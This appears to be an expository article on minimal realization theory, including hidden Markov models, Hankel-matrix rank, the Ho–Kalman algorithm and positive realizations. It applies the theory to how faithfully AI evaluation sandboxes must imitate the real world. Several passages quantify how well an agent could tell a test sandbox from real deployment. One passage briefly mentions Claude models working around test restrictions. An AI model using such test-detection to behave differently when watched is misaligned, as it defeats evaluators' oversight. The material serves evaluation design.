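# Minimal realization theory and how much of the world a sandbox must simulate

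## What a sandbox has to reproduce

Minimal realization theory is a branch of systems theory about finding the smallest machine that could have produced the outward behaviour in a given description. Control engineers developed it for physical systems such as heaters and motors, and mathematicians later extended it to random processes, including the probabilistic models behind speech recognition.

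The same question comes up in testing AI agents. A sandbox is an artificial environment that evaluators use in place of the real one to test an agent, and its builder has to decide how much of the real world to include. This matters in practice because evaluators have been replacing the live internet with simulated services. *ClawsBench* (2026) runs office agents on imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), Rijo reported that the AI company Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until new monitoring proves reliable.

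An agent bases all its beliefs about its surroundings on observations, such as a server's reply or a thermometer reading. If two worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities, the agent cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. This holds even if one world contains a mail server and ten thousand employees and the other is a short program. The builder of a sandbox can therefore use any machine that produces the right observations, preferably a small one, instead of copying the world.

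"The same probabilities" is a heavy demand, though. It covers whole sequences of observations as well as single ones. If the agent reads a file on Monday and again on Friday, the two readings have to agree as often as they would in reality, so something inside the sandbox must carry the contents of the file from Monday to Friday. That something is the sandbox's hidden state, and realization theory is a way of counting it. (In the cases up to the writable disk the agent only watches; once it acts, the match has to hold for every course of action it might take.)

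### Observation processes and the machines that produce them

Suppose the agent's observations are symbols from a finite alphabet, such as a and b. The observation process is the list of probabilities of every finite string the agent can receive, such as P(a), P(b), P(aa) and P(ab). A realization is a machine with internal state whose output has exactly these probabilities. Vidyasagar sets the same requirement in *The Realization Problem for Hidden Markov Models*, asking for a model that "perfectly reproduces the complete statistics" of a process. The order of a realization is its number of states or state dimensions. An order is hard to interpret without knowing the class of machine, because a process can have a small realization in one class and a large one, or none, in another.

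The most familiar class of models for random processes is the hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random among finitely many hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state (a Markov chain), and emits a visible symbol at each step. *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2014) defines an HMM's order as its number of hidden states and calls two HMMs equivalent when their outputs are statistically indistinguishable.

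Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The source has two hidden states:

| State | Chance of starting here | Emits a | Emits b | Moves to state 1 | Moves to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 0 |

At each step the source emits a symbol according to its present state and then moves. To get the probability of a string, put the chances into one matrix per symbol. The matrix T(a) has in row j and column i the chance that the source, being in state i, emits a and moves to state j. Its rows are (1/8, 1/5) and (3/8, 0). The rows of T(b) are (1/8, 4/5) and (3/8, 0). Write w for the starting vector (2/3, 1/3). Then

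T(a)w = (0.15, 0.25).

These two numbers are the chance that the source has emitted a and now sits in state 1, and the chance that it has emitted a and now sits in state 2. Their sum, 0.4, is P(a). A second multiplication, by T(a) or T(b), gives the strings of length two, and in general

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = 1·T(xₙ)···T(x₂)T(x₁)w,

where the 1 at the front stands for a row of ones and simply adds up the entries. For the four strings of length two the result is P(aa) = 0.125, P(ab) = 0.275, P(ba) = 0.225 and P(bb) = 0.375.

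The matrix entries don't have to be probabilities for this arithmetic to work. A quasi-HMM, which Jaeger calls an observable operator model, uses the same product formula but allows negative entries. Jaeger requires that the starting vector sum to 1, that each column of the sum of the matrices sum to 1, and that no string have a negative probability. The last condition covers infinitely many strings, and Jaeger admits that it doesn't help in constructing or checking a model.

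The two-state source also has a realization of this odd kind. It starts from (0.4, 0.6), and its matrices are T′(a), with rows (0.2, 0.075) and (0.8, −0.075), and T′(b), with rows (−0.3, 0.575) and (0.3, 0.425). Applying T′(a) to the start gives (0.125, 0.275), which are P(aa) and P(ab), and applying T′(b) gives (0.225, 0.375), which are P(ba) and P(bb). The probabilities agree for strings of every length, because the new matrices come from the old ones by a change of coordinates that preserves the sum of a vector's entries, and Jaeger proves that such a change leaves the process the same. Since −0.3 can't be a probability, the new matrices don't describe moves between hidden states. The two coordinates now stand for the chance that the next symbol is a and the chance that it is b. A sandbox could run on either version, and the agent would receive symbols with the same probabilities.

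### Why the output puts a floor under the number of states

The agent's side of the screen contains enough information to show that a machine must have at least so many states. The tool for this is the Hankel matrix, a table with pasts as rows and futures as columns. The entry in row p and column f is the joint probability P(pf) that the agent receives the string p and then the string f. The full table is infinite. For Jaeger's source its top corner, with the empty string included, is:

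| Past | Future: nothing yet | Future: a | Future: b |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.375 |

The rank of the matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others.

Now take any HMM with k states and cut a run at the moment between past and future. The machine is in some state s at the cut, and given that state the past has no further influence on the future. Summing over the possible states,

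P(pf) = Σₛ P(p, then in state s) · P(f from state s).

On the right, the factors P(f from state s) form k fixed rows, one for each state, and the past p affects only the weight given to each row. Every row of the Hankel matrix is therefore a weighted sum of the same k rows, so the matrix has rank at most k. This means an HMM needs at least r states to produce a Hankel matrix of rank r.

Huang and colleagues write this step as a factorization of the Hankel matrix into a tall matrix with k columns and a wide one with k rows. The argument does not depend on the sign of any entry, so it applies unchanged to quasi-HMMs. For quasi-HMMs the bound is also exact. Jaeger proves that a process of finite dimension m has a quasi-HMM of order m and none of lower order. The dimension is the number of linearly independent rows after dividing each row by the probability of its past, and this division does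 not change the rank. For HMMs the rank is only a lower bound on the number of states, and several of the later cases concern how far the true number can exceed it.

A finite corner of the table is enough to establish a bound, because adding rows and columns can never lower the rank. In Jaeger's source, take the four entries for the strings of length two. Their determinant is

0.125 × 0.375 − 0.275 × 0.225 = −0.015.

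The determinant is nonzero, so the two rows are independent and any realization needs at least two states. The probability that the next symbol is a depends on the previous symbol: it is 0.125/0.4 = 0.3125 after an a and 0.225/0.6 = 0.375 after a b. A one-state machine cannot store the previous symbol, so it would give the same probability in both cases.

The three-by-three corner does not increase the rank, because its top row equals 7/3 of the row for b minus the row for a. No larger corner will increase it either, since a two-state machine exists for this source and the rank therefore cannot exceed two. The smallest HMM and the smallest quasi-HMM for this source both have order two.

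The process is not stationary, because the starting vector differs from the chain's long-run distribution, (4/7, 3/7). The first symbol is *a* with probability 0.4, and the second is *a* with probability 0.35. Huang and colleagues consider only stationary processes, while Jaeger allows any start. The rank bound holds in both settings, provided that the pasts begin when the run begins.

### Four costs

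The question "How much of the world must the sandbox simulate?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may be useless for another.

Linear dimension is the rank of the Hankel matrix, which equals the order of the smallest quasi-HMM. It is usually the easiest of the four measures to compute. The number of states is the order of the smallest HMM, which is never below the linear dimension. Memory is the number of bits needed to record which state the machine is in. This is log₂ k for k equally likely states, and less on average if some states are more likely than others. Computing time per step is the computation done between one observation and the next.

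These can differ greatly. Imagine a wall of thirty lamps, all visible to the agent. At each step, each lamp independently switches between on and off with probability 1/10. Each of the 2³⁰ possible patterns of lit and unlit lamps gives a probability distribution over the next pattern, and these distributions are linearly independent.

| Cost | Jaeger's source | Thirty lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear dimension | 2 | 1,073,741,824 |
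| States of the smallest HMM | 2 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Memory | 1 bit | 30 bits |
| Work per step | 2 random draws | 30 random draws |

A cheap microcontroller could run the lamps even though they have an enormous number of states, so the logarithm of the number of states is probably a better measure of a simulation's size. The lamps also show that the size of a picture has little to do with the amount of hidden state. If a fair coin flip instead set each lamp at every step, the agent would see a wall that is just as busy, but each picture would be independent of the ones before it. The rank would fall to one, and a machine with a single state, and therefore no memory, would be enough.

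A model with low linear dimension can still take a lot of computation to run. An HMM can generate its output by occupying one state at a time, so it only has to store which state it is in. A quasi-HMM must store its entire vector. In Jaeger's procedure, each step computes the probability of every symbol from the vector, draws one, multiplies the vector by that symbol's matrix and rescales the result to sum to 1. In the original coordinates of the two-state source, the vector (2/3, 1/3) becomes (7/12, 5/12) after the symbol b. For order m, a step takes about m² multiplications, on numbers stored to adequate precision. A builder might therefore reasonably prefer an HMM with more states to a quasi-HMM with fewer dimensions.

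### Exact and approximate match

A sandbox is an exact match for the world when every finite string of observations has the same probability in both. Few real sandboxes will achieve this, so we need to measure how far they fall short. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) describes as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (A labelled Markov chain can be treated here as an HMM.) An event is any set of observation sequences, such as "the second symbol is b" or "the server fails twice within an hour". The distance d runs from 0, for equivalent processes, to 1, for processes that an observer can tell apart with certainty. It equals half the L₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all strings. *On Computing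 the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018) uses this relation to carry results about one distance over to the other.

Suppose a builder replaces Jaeger's source with a one-state machine that emits a with probability 0.4 every time. The rank bound rules out an exact match, but the approximate one is fairly good over a short run:

| String | Jaeger's source | One-state machine | Difference |
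|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.125 | 0.16 | −0.035 |
| ab | 0.275 | 0.24 | +0.035 |
| ba | 0.225 | 0.24 | −0.015 |
| bb | 0.375 | 0.36 | +0.015 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.1, so d = 0.05 over two symbols. The probability that the second symbol is b differs by this full amount, from 0.65 in the source to 0.60 in its replacement.

Testers care about d because it also limits how much an agent's behavior can differ between the sandbox and the real environment, however the agent works. An agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, perhaps with some private randomness. If the random part is fixed, whether the agent deletes a certain file depends only on the observations it receives. Deleting the file is then an event about observation strings, so its probability differs between world and sandbox by at most d. Averaging over the private randomness keeps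 the difference within d. If an agent deletes the file in 2% of sandbox runs and d is 0.01, it does so in between 1% and 3% of runs in the real environment.

The guarantee is weak for rare disasters. With the same d of 0.01, a behaviour with zero probability in the sandbox could still occur in one real run out of a hundred, for instance if an observation that the sandbox never produces triggers it. To exclude a failure that occurs once in a million runs, d must be about one in a million.

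The same number limits the agent's ability to recognise a test. Let a fair coin decide whether the agent faces the world or the sandbox, and let E be the set of observation sequences after which it guesses "world". It is right with probability

½·P(E in the world) + ½·(1 − P(E in the sandbox)) = ½ + ½·(P(E in the world) − P(E in the sandbox)),

and the difference in the last bracket is at most d. The accuracy is therefore at most (1 + d)/2, and an agent that picks the most telling event reaches this figure. Against the one-state machine above, two symbols allow 52.5%. With an exact match even a perfect reasoner is left with 50%.

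More data helps the agent. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) derives the bound for a related problem, in which a tester looks at N independent input–output pairs and must decide whether someone has tampered with a deployed model. The tester can be a simple rule, a language model acting as judge or anything else. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of answering "tampered" when the model has been tampered with and when it has not. This advantage is at most N times the distance for a single pair, and is exactly zero for every N if that distance is zero. The same inequality applies to an agent that combines its observations from N independent runs. It offers little protection to the one-state machine, whose distance is 0.05 per run, because after twenty runs the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the agent's advantage.

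One long run has the same effect as many short ones. The share of a's settles at 13/35, or about 0.371, in Jaeger's source and at 0.4 in the one-state machine. The event "the share of a's settles below 0.385" therefore has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the machine, so over an unlimited run the distance d is 1 and the agent can be sure which one it is in. Resetting the machine to 13/35 removes this difference, but neighbouring pairs still differ, with aa making up about 12.1% of pairs in the source and 13.8% in the machine. A figure for d should therefore be given with the length and number of runs it applies to.

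## A heated room: counting the states of a linear system

Engineers first solved the realization problem for linear systems, where the smallest order can be calculated exactly in a few lines of arithmetic. One example is a room with a heater and a thermometer. A test operator runs the heater, the agent reads the thermometer once an hour, and the sandbox has to produce the readings. Temperatures are in degrees above a constant outdoor temperature, and for now the thermometer makes no errors.

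The room stores heat in two places, the air and the walls. Each hour each store keeps 0.375 of its temperature and gains 0.125 of the other's, and the rest of the warmth leaks outdoors. One unit of heating raises the air by 2 degrees. Write x for the pair (air, walls), u for the heating and y for the reading. Then

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),  y(t) = C·x(t),

where A has rows (0.375, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.375), B = (2, 0) and C = (1, 0). Engineers call this a state-space form. Its order is the number of entries in x, here two.

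Suppose the room has cooled to the outdoor temperature and the operator gives one unit of heat, then leaves the heater off. The next readings are 2, 0.75, 0.3125, 0.140625 and so on. This list is the impulse response, and its k-th value is hₖ = C·Aᵏ⁻¹·B. The builder of the sandbox knows nothing about the walls and must work out from this list how many stores of heat the sandbox needs.

### One response covers every heating schedule

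De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, defines a linear system as one whose output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of the separate outputs. If the system is also time-invariant, a pulse has the same effect whenever it comes. The reading is therefore a sum of the after-effects of all earlier pulses:

y(t) = h₁u(t−1) + h₂u(t−2) + h₃u(t−3) + …

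If the operator gives 1 unit in the first hour and 3 in the second, the readings are 2, then 0.75 + 3 × 2 = 6.75, then 0.3125 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.5625. One experiment determines the readings for every possible schedule, including those nobody has tried and those an agent would choose if it took over the heater. Few other systems can be predicted this easily, and a builder shouldn't expect it of a file server.

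The experiment can also use an input other than a single pulse. *Data-Based Analysis of Relative Degree and Zero Dynamics in Linear Systems* (2026) restates a lemma of Willems and colleagues that one input–output record determines the whole behaviour of a controllable linear system if the input is varied enough. The input is varied enough when a Hankel matrix built from it has full row rank, and the number of rows required depends on the system's order. For the room five rows are enough, so nine hours of suitably irregular heating could replace the pulse. The builder does need an upper limit on the order to know whether the input is varied enough.

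### Stores that leave no trace

A real building has far more than two stores of heat, but the sandbox can leave out most of them. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed which. A system is controllable if inputs can steer its state anywhere, and observable if the outputs, together with the known inputs, determine its initial state. Kalman proved that any linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the input can reach them and whether they affect the output. The impulse response depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable, which is also the smallest linear realization of that response.

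A cellar that the heater warms but that returns no heat to the air is controllable but unobservable, so the sandbox can omit it. In one of Kalman's numerical examples, three of four state variables disappear in this way. Another example is an electrical network with an inductor and a capacitor chosen so that their effects on the current cancel. From rest, the network behaves at its terminals exactly like a resistor, so its smallest realization has order zero even though it has two stores of energy.

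The two-store count is right for a room that starts from rest, or in a state the heater could have produced. A different room might have a stone floor that the heater cannot warm but that is still hot from yesterday's sun. Because the floor is uncontrollable, it does not appear in the impulse response, yet it is observable, so it will warm the thermometer all evening. A sandbox builder who measures only the response from rest would leave the floor out, and the agent could notice.

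### Ho and Kalman's theorem

For a linear system the Hankel matrix contains response values instead of probabilities. Each row stands for a pulse at some time in the past and each column for a reading in the future:

| Pulse given | Next reading | Reading after that | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| this hour | 2 | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| one hour earlier | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.140625 |
| two hours earlier | 0.3125 | 0.140625 | 0.06640625 |

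The argument from the previous section carries over, because the entry in row i and column j is the product of C·Aʲ⁻¹ (how the state shows up later) and Aⁱ⁻¹·B (what the pulse left in the state). With n state variables, the matrix is the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n. Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) gives this proof. The lecture notes *State-Space Realization* (2008) describe the rank as the amount of memory of past inputs that the future outputs require.

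If the system is controllable and observable, both factors have rank n, and so does their product. In the room the factor for the future has rows (1, 0) and (0.375, 0.125), with determinant 0.125. The factor for the past has columns (2, 0) and (0.75, 0.25), with determinant 0.5. Their product is the upper-left two-by-two block of the table, and its determinant is

2 × 0.3125 − 0.75² = 0.0625 = 0.125 × 0.5.

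A one-store room therefore cannot give these readings. The three-by-three determinant is zero because the third row equals 0.75 times the second minus 0.125 times the first. Every later row is the same combination of the two before it, so the rank stays at two however large the table becomes.

Ho and Kalman proved the general theorem in 1966. The smallest order of a linear realization equals the rank of the infinite Hankel matrix, and any two realizations of that order differ only by a change of coordinates. Kalman credits the algorithm behind it to Ho, and notes that Youla and Tissi, and separately Silverman, found the basic results at almost the same time. In De Schutter's version the algorithm runs as follows:

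1. Fill a Hankel matrix H from the response, large enough that its rank has reached its final value n.
2. Factor H into a tall matrix P with n columns and a wide matrix Q with n rows.
3. Build a second matrix H′ of the same shape, starting from h₂ instead of h₁. Moving on by one step applies A once more, so H′ = P·A·Q.
4. Solve this equation for A. The first column of Q is B and the first row of P is C.

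For the room, let P be the identity matrix and Q the two-by-two block H. The inverse of H has rows (5, −12) and (−12, 32), and H′ has rows (0.75, 0.3125) and (0.3125, 0.140625). Multiplying H′ by the inverse gives

A = [[0, 1], [−0.125, 0.75]], with B = (2, 0.75) and C = (1, 0).

This matrix looks nothing like the one for air and walls, but it produces the same readings. Its first coordinate is the present reading and its second is what the next reading will be if the heater stays off. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which its two independent patterns of warmth shrink each hour, are 0.5 and 0.25. The original room has the same two: the sum of the air and wall temperatures halves each hour, while their difference falls to a quarter. A third version of the room could have two separate stores with these decay rates and no exchange of heat at all. An agent with only a heater and a thermometer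 can't find out which version it is in. (The entry −0.125 does no harm, since a linear state may be any number; insisting on non-negative states can raise the count, as the daily-cycle case will show.)

The theorem determines the linear dimension, one of the four measures in the previous section. The sandbox has to store two real numbers, and the number of bits they need depends on the thermometer's resolution. Running the model takes a few multiplications per hour.

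### What a finite record leaves open

The theorem assumes the whole infinite response, but a builder has only the beginning of it. Tether (1970), in *Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data*, therefore looked for the smallest linear system that matches the first N values, called a minimal partial realization. Starting from rest, such a system gives the right output for the first N steps under any input, because later response values don't yet affect the output. If a test lasts N hours, the builder needs only the first N response values, even if the real building has infinite order.

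A model that fits the first N readings can fail on later ones. After the readings 2 and 0.75, a single store that keeps 0.375 of its warmth per hour fits perfectly, but it predicts 0.28125 for the third reading, which is actually 0.3125. Fitting all three readings requires order two, and any fourth reading would still fit some room of that order. Once the fourth is known, only one model of order two can fit. Gragg and Lindquist (1983), in *On the Partial Realization Problem*, prove the general rule for systems with one input and one output. If the smallest order that fits is n, the fit is unique exactly when the record has at least 2n values. A shorter record of N values leaves 2n − N parameters free.

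Even when only one system of the lowest possible order fits the data, it can predict the next value incorrectly. Gragg and Lindquist work through the response 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, … . A system of order one fits the first three values. The fourth value raises the minimum order to three, skipping two, and only one system of order three fits the first six values. That system predicts 6 for the seventh value, but the actual value is 5, which raises the minimum order to four, where it stays. The builder could have known when to stop only by knowing from another source that the order was at most four, and then eight values would have been enough.

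A long delay can add many more states. Suppose a duct carries a puff of warm air around the building and back to the thermometer. Exactly 1,000 hours after each unit of heating, the puff raises one reading by 0.01 degrees and then vanishes. Kalman shows that a single-output response whose only nonzero value comes at step r has order r. The room has order 2 and no zero eigenvalues, so adding the duct raises the order to 1,002. The extra states form a queue that stores the amount of heating in each of the last 1,000 hours.

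The first 999 response values are the same with or without the duct, so no algorithm could detect the duct from them. Every Hankel matrix built from these values, up to size 500 by 500, has rank two, and the unique model of order two matches all 999. It does not match the thousandth value, and by Gragg and Lindquist's rule the smallest order that fits all 1,000 values rises to 998.

The queue also takes few computing resources to run. If the heater can only be on or off, the queue needs 1,000 bits of memory and hardly any arithmetic. The order is large because the sandbox has to store many separate values, each of them trivial.

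### Leaving out the faint parts

Most builders would drop an echo of 0.01 degrees. The rank doesn't help with that choice, because a faint store adds as much to it as a strong one. The singular values of a matrix do reflect this difference in strength. They are the non-negative weights, in decreasing order, in a decomposition of the matrix into rank-one pieces, and the number of nonzero weights is the rank. The singular values of the infinite Hankel matrix, called Hankel singular values, measure how strongly each dimension of the state connects past inputs to future outputs.

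The room's Hankel singular values are about 2.351 and 0.049. The second store is real but contributes little. Balanced truncation, a standard method, rewrites the system so that each state variable corresponds to one Hankel singular value, then deletes the variables with the smallest values. Sarkar, Rakhlin and Dahleh (2019), in *Nonparametric Finite Time LTI System Identification*, quote its error bound, which is that the worst-case gain of the error is at most twice the sum of the deleted singular values. Gain here is the size of the whole output sequence divided by the size of the whole input sequence, where size is the square root of the sum of squares.

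Deleting the weaker dimension leaves a one-store room with an hourly factor of about 0.389:

| | Two-store room | One-store replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First reading after a pulse | 2 | 1.993 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.776 |
| Third | 0.3125 | 0.302 |
| Fourth | 0.1406 | 0.118 |
| Final reading under constant heating of 1 | 3.33 | 3.26 |

The bound promises an error gain of at most 0.099, and the final readings differ by 0.07.

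With a perfect thermometer, an agent that knows both models could tell them apart at the first reading, so the total variation distance d would be 1. An imperfect thermometer helps the builder. If both rooms have independent Gaussian reading errors with standard deviation s, then d = 2Φ(e/(2s)) − 1, where e is the size of the whole sequence of temperature differences between the rooms and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. After one pulse, e is about 0.046. With s = 0.1 degrees, this gives d ≈ 0.18, and an ideal guesser would identify the room correctly 59% of the time. Under constant heating, the small temperature difference recurs every hour, and after 100 hours d is above 0.99. The Hankel singular values limit e, and therefore d, for any given heating schedule, but the limit on e grows with the amount of heating, so a long test with a lot of heating can still distinguish the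 rooms.

The truncation bound can be very loose. Taken alone, the echo in the duct has 1,000 Hankel singular values, all equal to 0.01. The bound is twice their sum, or 20, but deleting the echo causes an error gain of only 0.01. Sarkar and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system of order n repeats its input with a faint echo of strength a. They replace it with a system of order two and show that the squared error is at most about 4n²a² relative to the input, which is tiny when na is small. (One state would have been enough, because their replacement's response is a 1 followed by zeros.) They conclude that an effective order matters more than n. For a sandbox this seems right as long as nothing the test measures depends on the echo.

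### When the measurements are noisy

So far the builder's data have been exact. Measurement errors make the rank test unreliable, because a matrix with random errors in its entries almost always has full rank. Gragg and Lindquist called rank determination under noise "inherently ill posed". De Schutter describes the usual remedy, due to Kung, which is to compute the singular values of the noisy Hankel matrix, keep those that look significant, and apply Ho's algorithm to what remains.

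The difficulty is deciding which singular values are significant. With noise-free data, a test can raise the assumed order until the estimated order stops growing, as *Continuous Time Identification of Linear Systems* (2026) does for continuous-time systems. On a third-order example, assumed orders of 1, 3 and 4 gave estimates of 1, 3 and 3, and the procedure stopped. With noisy data, a threshold must replace exact zeros. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) requires the relevant singular value to exceed the size of the noise, because noise alone can satisfy a bare rank condition. A stronger input, such as a higher heater setting in the room, widens the margin because the signal grows with the input and the measurement noise doesn't.

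*Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (Zheng, Jedra and Proutière, 2025) gives a guarantee for the threshold with finite data. The method estimates the Hankel matrix by least squares and discards every singular value below a threshold ξ. The guarantee assumes a controllable and observable linear system that starts from rest, with independent Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian measurement errors. The Hankel matrix must have at least n + 1 block rows and columns, so the user needs an upper limit on the order. For a single long run, the user must also know an upper bound β on the system's gain.

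If ξ is at least twice the estimation error, the method never counts too many states. If ξ is also at most two-thirds of sₙ, the smallest nonzero singular value of the true Hankel matrix, it counts exactly n. The estimation error shrinks as 1/√T with the number of samples T, so the number of samples needed to count all n states grows as 1/sₙ², and a store of heat so faint that it makes sₙ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data to detect.

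Zheng and colleagues simulated a system of order five with three inputs, two outputs and reading errors a tenth the size of the inputs. Their estimate of the order, averaged over 20 trials, reached five after about 5,000 samples. With less data the estimated order was wrong, but the estimated response was still almost as accurate as that of an algorithm that knew the order in advance. This may be the more useful finding for a sandbox builder, who needs accurate readings more than the correct number of states.

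The guarantee is very conservative. For the room, a matrix with three rows and columns has sₙ ≈ 0.042, and the gain is 10/3. With inputs of standard deviation 1 and 95% confidence, the formulas for a single run require roughly 19 million hourly readings, or more than 2,000 years of data. The formula for many short runs, each starting from rest, does not involve the gain, and with reading errors of 0.1 degrees it requires only a few thousand. Resetting the room between experiments evidently reduces the data needed by a large factor, at least for the proof. The minimum amount of data that any method needs is still an open question, and Zheng and colleagues leave lower limits on the error in estimating the Hankel matrix and its rank to future work.

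Sarkar and colleagues' method works without the true order by letting the order of the model grow with the amount of data. It also allows random disturbances inside the system. The error in a model of order k depends on the k-th singular value, so a builder can learn the dimensions with large singular values first and leave out those with small ones.

Systems with many states and few outputs are harder still. *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* (2024) studies a family of methods that includes Ho and Kalman's. For the systems it covers, sensitivity to errors grows faster than any polynomial in the ratio of states to outputs. The room already shows this tendency, since its second singular value is about 1/48 of the first. A pure delay such as the duct's echo is an exception. The echo's singular values are all equal, and it is hard to find because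 of the wait before it arrives.

### Watching without touching the heater

If nobody runs the heater and random draughts disturb the air instead, there is no impulse response to measure. The same rank test then works on the covariances between readings at different times, if the readings form a stationary Gaussian process with mean zero. These covariances determine all the probabilities of such a process, and they follow the same pattern as the impulse response, C·Aᵏ⁻¹·G, with a vector G in place of B. The rank of their Hankel matrix is the order of the smallest linear Gaussian model.

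Let the draughts act on the air as the heater did, with variance 1. The covariances of readings one, two and three hours apart are then about 1.790, 0.757 and 0.344. The determinant 1.790 × 0.344 − 0.757² is about 0.043, and the three-by-three determinant is again zero, so an observer who only watches also counts two stores. (For sources that emit symbols, covariances are no longer enough, and the Hankel matrix goes back to containing joint probabilities.)

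Estimating covariances well takes many readings. *Finite Sample Analysis of Subspace Identification for Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds that, under its conditions, the smallest relevant singular value shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the ratio of states to outputs. The data needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grow faster than any polynomial in that ratio. A building with fifty stores of heat and one thermometer may have a definite order that would take longer than a human lifetime to measure.

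## A repeating daily cycle: when states must be non-negative

The heated room's model could use negative numbers, but many quantities a sandbox must track cannot fall below zero, such as goods in a warehouse, the concentration of a drug, jobs in a queue or the probability of being in a hidden state. Engineers call a linear system positive if its state and output stay non-negative from every non-negative starting state and under every non-negative input. This holds exactly when A, B and C have no negative entries. For example, if one store holds one unit and the others are empty, then with no input the contents at the next step are a column of A, so a negative entry in that column would make a store's contents negative.

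A positive realization is a linear realization whose matrices have no negative entries. The smallest order of such a realization is the positive order of the response. It can't be less than the linear order, since every positive realization is also a linear one, but it can be much larger. *Minimal positive realizations* (Benvenuti, 2022) surveys what is known about the positive order and treats finding a hidden Markov model as a more complicated version of the same problem.

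### One state for every hour

Suppose a sandbox has to show an agent the traffic on a website, in thousands of visitors per hour. Traffic peaks at midnight, falls to zero at noon and repeats every day. A pulse at midnight starts the system, and k hours later the reading is

hₖ = 1 + cos(2πk/24).

A linear realization needs only three state variables: a constant and the two coordinates of a point that moves around a circle by 15 degrees an hour. A cycle of any length q ≥ 3 also has linear order 3, because its response has three poles (eigenvalues of A that appear in the response), 1, e^(2πi/q) and e^(−2πi/q). The 24-hour realization is not positive, because the matrix that rotates the point contains the negative entry −sin 15°.

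A ring of 24 stores gives a positive realization. The pulse puts one unit into the first store, the whole unit moves on by one store each hour, and the reading is the content of each store times the traffic for that hour. No smaller positive realization exists, because of a theorem of Perron and Frobenius about the dominant eigenvalues of a matrix, which are those with the largest absolute value, ρ. For a non-negative n-by-n matrix, they are all the solutions of λᵏ = ρᵏ, for one or more values of k that add up to at most n. The poles of the response must be among the eigenvalues of A. If ρ = 1, the pole e^(2πi/24) must solve λᵏ = 1 for one of these k. That k must be a multiple of 24, so n is at least 24.

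The argument has a gap, because A might have a larger eigenvalue that never affects the readings, and then the poles would not be dominant. Benvenuti and Farina close this gap in *A Tutorial on the Positive Realization Problem* with a lemma showing that whenever this happens, a smaller positive realization exists whose largest eigenvalue does match the response.

The flow of stock also shows why. If stock can return to its starting store by routes of 5 and 7 hours, it spreads out over the stores and the pattern fades. For a 24-hour pattern to persist without fading, every return route must take a multiple of 24 hours, which requires 24 stores.

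The positive order therefore depends on how many time steps it takes to complete a whole number of periods. The main lunar tide has a period of about 12.42 hours. Sampled once an hour, the cycle 1 + cos(2πk/12.42) needs 621 states, because 50 tides take exactly 621 hours and no smaller number of tides takes a whole number of hours. Rounding the period to 12.4 hours reduces this to 62 states, and rounding to 12.5 hours reduces it to 25. The response 1 + cos k has a period of 2π hours, so no whole number of periods takes a whole number of hours, and it has no positive realization of any finite order. Benvenuti and Farina prove this for every step angle that is an irrational multiple of π. All these cycles have linear order 3.

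The ring of 24 needs less memory than its size suggests. After a single pulse the unit is always in one store, so a program only has to remember which one, which takes about 4.6 bits. A builder who cares only about the readings can also keep the three-number version. If the three numbers stored are the next three readings, the state never goes negative in use. Benvenuti calls such a realization quasi-positive. The guarantee covers only states that non-negative inputs can produce from rest. From the stored readings 0, 1, 0, the next reading would be about −2.93. The stricter requirement, that every non-negative state stays non-negative, matters when the states stand for separate things that can be filled one at a time, such as warehouses or the states of a Markov chain.

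### Cycles that fade

For each n, Karpelevich found the region of the complex plane that contains every eigenvalue of every non-negative n-by-n matrix with ρ = 1. For n = 3, it is the triangle with corners at the three cube roots of 1, together with the line segment from −1 to 1. As n grows, the region fills more of the unit disc, but it touches the unit circle only at the points e^(2πia/b), where a and b are integers and b is no larger than n. A response with ρ = 1 and a pole outside the region for n needs more than n states.

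Let the daily swing in traffic shrink by a factor r each hour, so that hₖ = 1 + rᵏ·cos(2πk/24). The poles are now 1 and r·e^(±2πi/24). Between the points 1 and e^(2πi/n) the edge of the n-th region is a straight line, so for n up to 24 the poles lie inside it when

r ≤ cos(π/n) / cos(π/12 − π/n).

This gives a lower bound on the number of states. For the upper bound, Benvenuti reports a construction with m states that works if the complex poles lie inside a regular polygon with m corners, one of them at 1, and the swing is no larger than the constant part. The edge of that polygon is the same straight line, so the two bounds meet:

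| Loss of swing per hour | Linear order | Positive order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 24 |
| 1% | 3 | 19 |
| 10% | 3 | 7 |
| 30% | 3 | 3 |

A builder gains little by letting the cycle fade slowly. If the swing shrinks by 1% an hour, it loses about a fifth of its size in a day, and the builder needs only five fewer states.

### The cone theorem

Eigenvalues depend only on the matrix A, but B and C must be non-negative too. A geometric theorem accounts for all three matrices by using cones, which are sets of states that contain every sum and every non-negative multiple of their members.

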